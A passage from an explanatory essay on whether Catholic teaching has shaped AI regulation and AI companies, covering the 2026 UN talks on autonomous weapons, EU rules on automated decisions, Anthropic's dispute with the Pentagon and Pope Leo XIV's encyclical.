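The parties instead gave the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The experts will also recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). This goes slightly further than their previous mandate, from 2023, which covered only the "elements" of an instrument. But it does not commit anyone to a binding treaty, and one government can still block the result in 2028.

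Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer's complaint that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

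According to the Guardian, Russia led the opposition and stalled from the first day. Activists also blamed the United States, which was reluctant to accept a binding treaty, but diplomats in the talks said the Americans looked for a compromise, while they accused the Russians of bad faith. More than 100 states wanted a new law. The Guardian describes European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or open to one. Yet it also lists Britain, France, Germany, Turkey, Japan and South Korea among the states that opposed a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Those governments may have been willing to accept a protocol even though it was not their first choice. Russia was not the only state with doubts, even if its objections decided the outcome that night.

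Judged by the mandate's wording, the Holy See has had little success. The binding treaty it wanted is still possible, but the mandate does not include the moratorium, so armies can keep developing and fielding these weapons while the experts meet.

### The case against a treaty

Some governments argued in Geneva that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, is already sufficient to govern autonomous weapons. It forbids attacks on civilians whatever weapon a soldier uses, so using a drone that could not tell a farmer from a fighter would be unlawful in a village. The Holy See's diplomats replied that obeying this law is necessary but does not settle whether anyone may delegate lethal force to a machine. They appealed to the Martens clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, under which the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people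 in cases no treaty covers.

Religious bodies can use the clause in the legal argument, because a declaration by leaders of many faiths is some evidence of what the public conscience demands. But lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit a weapon by itself, and opinion polls might be better evidence. A simpler reply, which doesn't depend on the clause, is that existing law does not specify how much control a commander must have over a weapon that picks its own targets. Each government can therefore set its own standard, and the officer with 20 seconds per target may meet some of those standards.

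Russia also called restrictions premature. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, wanted the conference to deal with organisational matters first, according to HeadTopics' *UN Geneva Conference Deliberates on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Regulations* (2026). A rule written around today's drones might fit later weapons badly, but the parties to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had used them widely. Activists say that drones able to choose their own targets have already attacked in some conflicts, so governments have less time than they had with lasers.

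The hardest objection to a treaty is that it would restrain the governments that obey it and leave their rivals with faster weapons. Inspectors would struggle to catch violations, because a software change can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. The Holy See's diplomats suggest that AI could help verify arms-control agreements, but it would not help much if legal and illegal drones differ only in their code.

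Supporters of a treaty can point to the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, which governments negotiated outside the CCW and without the consent of every military power. Those bans made the weapons harder to defend in public, even for some governments that never signed. But several states near Russia, including heavily Catholic Poland, have since left the mine treaty because they wanted mines for their own defence. A government that expects an invasion may also accept a machine's decision to kill if it would help to defend the country, though Catholic teaching rejects it even then.

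### Who else made the same demand?

The most serious rival explanation is the influence of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which has a recognised role in developing and promoting the law of armed conflict. It wants a binding instrument that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its proposal is close to the Holy See's but has clearer limits. In August 2026 its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly called for urgent rules. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (Irish Times, 2026) quotes their warning that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line".

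That warning could have come from a papal speech, and so could the Red Cross's statement after the conference that governments should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. Secular organisations reached the same moral language through the law of war and their experience with victims of war, so its presence in a UN document is not a sign of religious influence.

Human rights groups have an equally strong claim to have influenced the rules. They ran much of the campaign, and secular critics argued for a ban early on. Peter Asaro made his legal argument in 2012, two years before the Geneva talks began and twelve years before Pope Francis made the case to the G7.

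Military lawyers agree with part of this position, but for a different reason. They hold that the rules of war bind people, and that a commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. A weapon cannot make that judgement for the commander. Many do not ask for a treaty, because they think commanders can meet their existing duties by testing weapons and limiting where they use them. Their view helps to explain why even reluctant governments speak of human control.

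The seven small and medium-sized states that proposed negotiations seem to have been moved more by security interests than by Catholicism, although all but New Zealand have large Catholic populations or a long Catholic history. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico also led the diplomacy behind the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, and New Zealand strongly supported it. Their governments have long believed that countries without powerful armies are safer when law restrains the countries that have them. That interest, unlike religion, explains why New Zealand joined the proposal. It also helps explain why France, which has a Catholic history and a large arms industry, preferred a non-binding agreement.

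Religious bodies may still have made a difference. A pope can get these weapons covered in newspapers that ignore expert groups, and Catholic or Buddhist campaigners may reach people who distrust human rights organisations. The Associated Press mentioned Leo alongside humanitarian groups in its report on the outcome. Such publicity could have an effect over many years, even if that effect isn't visible in any vote.

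The Holy See's distinct influence would be easiest to identify in the proposals for a moratorium and an AI organisation, because fewer of the other participants made them central to their case. Governments have adopted neither proposal.

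## Has religious teaching influenced AI law or the AI companies?

European lawmakers limited automated decisions decades before any pope wrote about AI, so Catholic teaching on AI cannot be the source of those limits. Religious bodies have since taken part in a treaty negotiation, a G7 summit, an American lawsuit and many meetings with AI companies. Anthropic had already refused to let the Pentagon use its models in autonomous weapons when Catholic scholars backed the company in the lawsuit.

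### Europe's older rule

In 1978 France barred judges from basing a decision about someone's conduct on an automated personality profile. The European Union took up the idea in its 1995 data protection directive, and again in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in May 2018, almost two years before the Rome Call. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way.

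The reasoning behind the rule is older too. In 1992 the European Commission, explaining a draft of the directive, warned that a machine's result can look so objective that an official gives it too much weight and abdicates his own responsibility. Francis gave the G7 leaders much the same warning in 2024, so he can't have been the Commission's source.

Article 22 has exceptions. A bank may refuse the baker automatically if it needs to do so for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if she has given explicit consent. If the bank relies on the contract or her consent, she can give her side of the story, contest the refusal and require the bank to have a person step in. These rights are close to Leo's demand that people be able to challenge such decisions.

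In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a version of the approval arrangement. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied scores to lenders and argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a bank probably can't avoid Article 22 by having an officer click through two hundred refusals in a morning.

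Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can understand a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The high-risk list includes systems used in credit scoring, hiring, public benefits and the courts. Those who use these systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

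| Arrangement for the baker's loan | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 | Catholic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Usually does not apply, because an officer decides | The officer must be able to understand and override the score | Acceptable |
| Approval with one click | Probably applies if the officer relies heavily on the score | The same, with attention to automation bias | Delegation, if the officer has no time or information |
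| Automatic refusal | Barred unless an exception applies | Allowed if trained people can monitor and stop the system | Warning against full delegation |

The duties on high-risk systems are not yet in force. An amending law postponed those for lending, hiring and the courts from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

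Article 14 also has secular origins. An expert group advising the Commission put "human agency and oversight" first among its seven requirements for trustworthy AI in April 2019, ten months before the Rome Call. The Act's ban on some kinds of social scoring resembles Leo's objection to algorithms that select who is worthy, but the Commission had already proposed it in 2021. The Act exempts systems built only for military use, so it contains nothing like the Church's strictest rule, against machines that kill.

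A Catholic could still claim an older and less direct influence. The historian Samuel Moyn argued in *Christian Human Rights* (2015) that Catholic thinkers and politicians did much to put the dignity of the human person into constitutions and declarations in the 1930s and 1940s. European privacy law draws on that language. If Moyn is right, the officials who wrote these rules may have been applying a partly Catholic idea without having read any Church teaching on AI. But Kantians and others also claim human dignity as their idea, and Moyn's history is not evidence that anything the Vatican has published since 2020 had an influence.

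### A treaty and a summit

The Holy See was more directly involved in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. The Holy See is an observer there and was one of eleven non-member states that took part in negotiating the convention.

The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024. It obliges governments to respect human dignity and individual autonomy when they or others use AI, and to provide remedies when that use violates people's human rights. But the Council had already put "dignity" in the title of its 1997 convention on biology and medicine, so the word's use here does not show that the Holy See influenced the text. The convention does not require a human to make any particular decision, and it does not cover national defence.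 The Holy See was not among the ten parties that signed on the first day.

In June 2024, Francis became the first pope to appear at the G7 (Duffy and Lamb, 2025, *Pope Leo calls for an ethical AI framework*). He asked the leaders to ban lethal autonomous weapons. In their communiqué, issued the same day, they instead encouraged more states to endorse a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which permits such weapons under certain conditions. Officials negotiate these texts for months before a summit, so his speech could hardly have changed this one.

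Popes also speak to lawmakers directly. On 21 August 2026, Leo XIV addressed the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose theme that year was human dignity and AI (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). The legislators who heard him can introduce and vote on bills, so if one of them credited the pope when sponsoring a bill, that would be evidence that he had persuaded them.

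### Doctors and bishops in the United States

One of the American laws closest to the Catholic rule on medical treatment was sponsored by a doctors' group, the California Medical Association. Since January 2025, it has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional, not a health insurer's software, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. California's governor signed the bill in September 2024, four months before the Vatican departments issued their own rule in *Antiqua et Nova*.

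The law restricts insurers' use of software to refuse, delay or change treatment, but they may still let it approve requests. The same distinction appears in the moderate version of the mercy argument. Doctors reached it without the doctrine of grace, because they had seen patients go without treatment.

In June 2025 the chairmen of several committees of the US Catholic bishops' conference also sent Congress a letter with principles for AI policy, on subjects from family life to warfare. The government has kept a looser standard on weapons. American law does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, according to Crux (2026), and defence policy requires only that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to a 2018 government paper, the meaning of "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the circumstances.

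### Fourteen scholars go to court

Catholic scholars had a chance to oppose that looser standard in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, notes that the company allowed the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for lethal autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans.

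President Trump told government agencies on 27 February to stop working with Anthropic, and the company sued on 9 March, according to OSV News' *Catholic moral theologians, ethicists back Anthropic in government AI showdown*. By then the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The label, which had previously been for foreign adversaries, barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the defence department.

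On 13 March fourteen Catholic theologians, philosophers and ethicists filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the federal court in California. *Catholic Moral Theologians, Ethicists Back Anthropic in Government AI Showdown*, from the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, quotes their argument that autonomous weapons "problematically obscure human agency" and shift responsibility from people to machines. Joseph Vukov, a philosopher and one of the brief's principal authors, described this responsibility gap to Crux by asking whom people should blame if a weapon makes a poor decision and no human was involved. The scholars conceded that Catholic teaching does not treat privacy as an absolute right, but they thought that mass surveillance by the military clearly violated that right.

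The scholars wrote as individuals, so their brief has no teaching authority. Anthropic had already refused, so the brief did not prompt its refusal. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons. His judgement was about present technology, whereas the scholars believe that no system can ever be trusted with such decisions, a difference they noted in their brief. Brian Green, another author, said that the Church and the company might one day disagree, "but for now our visions align".

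In August a judge in California, Rita Lin, found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law, which covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" how a product functions. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law did not require bad intent.

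Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems for now, although Anthropic said it was considering further review.

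The scholars filed their brief in the court where Anthropic won, but they had less influence than that may suggest. Lin reportedly ruled for the company because officials had punished it for speaking out, and a judge can reach that conclusion while approving of autonomous weapons. The appeals court did not need to judge those weapons either. Neither ruling gave Catholic teaching on lethal force any standing in American law.

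### What Leo asks of developers

In paragraphs 107 and 111 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo discusses the people who build AI. He objects to alignment, the developers' term for making a system's behaviour match the values they intend, when only a few people have set those values.

This objection applies even if alignment succeeds, whereas the usual worry is that it might fail. Suppose banks in thirty countries use the same lending model, which its maker has trained to balance the risk of default against the value of a second chance. The training works perfectly, and a baker gets her loan. But neither she nor any parliament had a say in that balance, and the better the training works, the more closely the banks' decisions follow the maker's view.

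A developer could reply that somebody has to choose, since Francis himself said that no technology is neutral. So Leo's objection makes most sense as a demand about who takes part in the choice and who can overturn it.

Leo's criticism of private power also complicates the case for Anthropic. The Pentagon's supporters can say that a few people at a company were setting limits for an elected government, which is the sort of power he criticises. The scholars can answer that Anthropic had only refused to supply something, and that the government was free to look for another supplier. They can add that a limit may be right whoever sets it. That is a fair defence of these two limits, but it doesn't help decide what should happen when a company sets a bad limit. For that, Leo needs some authority above the companies.

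Leo discussed that authority on 30 October 2026 at a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life and the Future of Life Institute, an American group that works on the dangers of AI. The audience included the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Leo called for international institutions and said they would need "shared standards, independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", so that people can examine and challenge decisions about AI and obtain remedies for harm, according to the Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race*.

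In the rest of the address, Leo asked more of developers themselves. He said the future of AI depends on human choices, and that people have a duty to guide its applications, change them and, "when necessary", reject them. He valued a reliable system that serves people above an exceptionally powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. For a company, that could mean holding back its strongest model while a rival sells its own. He also warned that those who see only a race to win may forget the people left behind, and he wanted the benefits to reach those most in need.

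The Pope then repeated that machines are tools, not persons, and opposed giving them rights or legal personality. He said this would leave people harmed by a system to confront "a faceless entity", according to Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*. A parliament could grant a system legal personality and still keep its owner liable, so his argument is strongest against forms of legal personality that release the humans involved from liability.

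The published English and Italian versions of his third point differ. In English, Leo warned that a person placed on a "target list" may be reduced to a data point, and asked for human "oversight" of decisions about life, freedom and force. In the Vatican's Italian text, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), he speaks of a list of suspects, which covers police work as well as war, and of *controllo umano*. *Controllo* can mean either checking or control, so the Italian somewhat supports the view that he was not relaxing the encyclical's rule, which he cited at that point.

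### An atheist beside the pope

Leo presented *Magnifica Humanitas* on 25 May 2026, and the National Catholic Reporter noted that he was the first pope to present an encyclical in person. One of the other speakers was Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's research into how its models work internally. Fortune (2026) called him a curious choice because he is a billionaire and a self-declared atheist.

In *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* (Olah, 2026), Olah said that every leading AI laboratory, including his own, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing. He listed the need to make money, the wish to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, pride and ambition. He therefore asked for informed critics outside the industry "who will tell the labs when we are failing". According to The Next Web's *From the Vatican stage, Anthropic’s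 Chris Olah says AI cannot be steered*, no leader of a major AI company had made this argument on such a large stage before.

Olah also wanted the Church's help with three questions: how poor countries can share in the gains, what a good human life looks like when AI is everywhere, and what AI models are. He was less certain about the last question than his hosts were. His team keeps finding internal states in the models that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and he said he did not know what that meant. Leo had already written in paragraph 99 that AI systems feel neither joy nor pain, and he still held that view in October, when he quoted the passage again.

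The launch followed a long series of meetings. Duffy and Lamb reported that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Meta and Palantir sent people to a conference on AI in Rome in June 2025, and that Leo sent it a message asking for an "ethical criterion" that respects human dignity. That November he wrote to the Builders AI Forum that he hoped for AI that is "intelligent, relational and guided by love" (Leo XIV, 2025). Olah said that Anthropic had talked with leaders from several faiths and cultures.

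Technology companies can also influence religious teaching through such meetings. According to OSV News, Leo said that his encyclical "was born from listening", including to enthusiastic technology leaders, worried parents and teachers, and people alarmed by autonomous weapons. At the launch, he accepted what he called Olah's invitation "to walk together" (Leo XIV, 2026, *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*).

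One published company policy does name Catholic clergy. In January 2026 Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude, the document that sets out the values it wants its models to have. The company thanked fifteen outsiders for their comments, including Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in California, and Bishop Paul Tighe, a Vatican official who had signed *Antiqua et Nova* a year earlier. The acknowledgement does not record what the two men proposed or which passages changed as a result. The constitution differs from the Vatican's position on at least one subject, Claude's moral status, which it describes as deeply uncertain. Leo could also still object that a few people had set the values, even with comments from fifteen outsiders.

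### Prestige at little cost?

A sceptic would say that the companies gain a lot and commit to little. Anthropic raised $65 billion in 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion and filed a draft prospectus for a public share sale. That year its co-founder appeared next to the pope as a man of conscience. He made no binding promise there, either to keep any decision with humans or to let the critics he invited see anything the company would rather keep private. Even his frankness about incentives could help the company, since customers may trust a firm more for admitting that it is under pressure.

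Green, who had helped write the court brief, defended the Vatican's choice of Olah as speaker. In the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, he said Olah was "probably the right person" out of everyone in the industry. Green thinks that Anthropic takes ethics seriously, and Olah's earlier contacts with religious leaders suggest that his interest predates the invitation.

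The Pentagon dispute is a better reply to the charge that Anthropic's virtue requires little sacrifice. Anthropic lost a large contract and access to a major customer because it would not drop its two limits. Brian Boyd, a co-author of the brief, praised an "imperfect corporation" for giving up profit and accepting risk. But the dispute shows more about the company than about religion's influence on it. Anthropic's stated reasons were the unreliability of current systems and the danger to democratic values, and it had suffered much of the loss before the encyclical existed.

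Some investors in the industry have been hostile to Pope Leo. Marc Andreessen answered the pope's November 2025 appeal for moral discernment with a mocking meme, which he later deleted, and Peter Thiel said in June 2026 that Leo was "working for the Chinese Communists", according to *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons* in Letters from Leo, a newsletter sympathetic to the pope. Their hostility suggests that some investors see his teaching as a threat to their interests. It also means that he has not persuaded some of the people who fund AI companies.

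Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons could provide a clearer test of religious influence. Anthropic currently opposes this use because the software isn't reliable enough, while the Church would oppose it even if the software were reliable. If the software became reliable and Anthropic then declared the limit permanent, saying that religious critics had convinced it, that would be good evidence of persuasion, because the company's original reason would no longer explain the policy.
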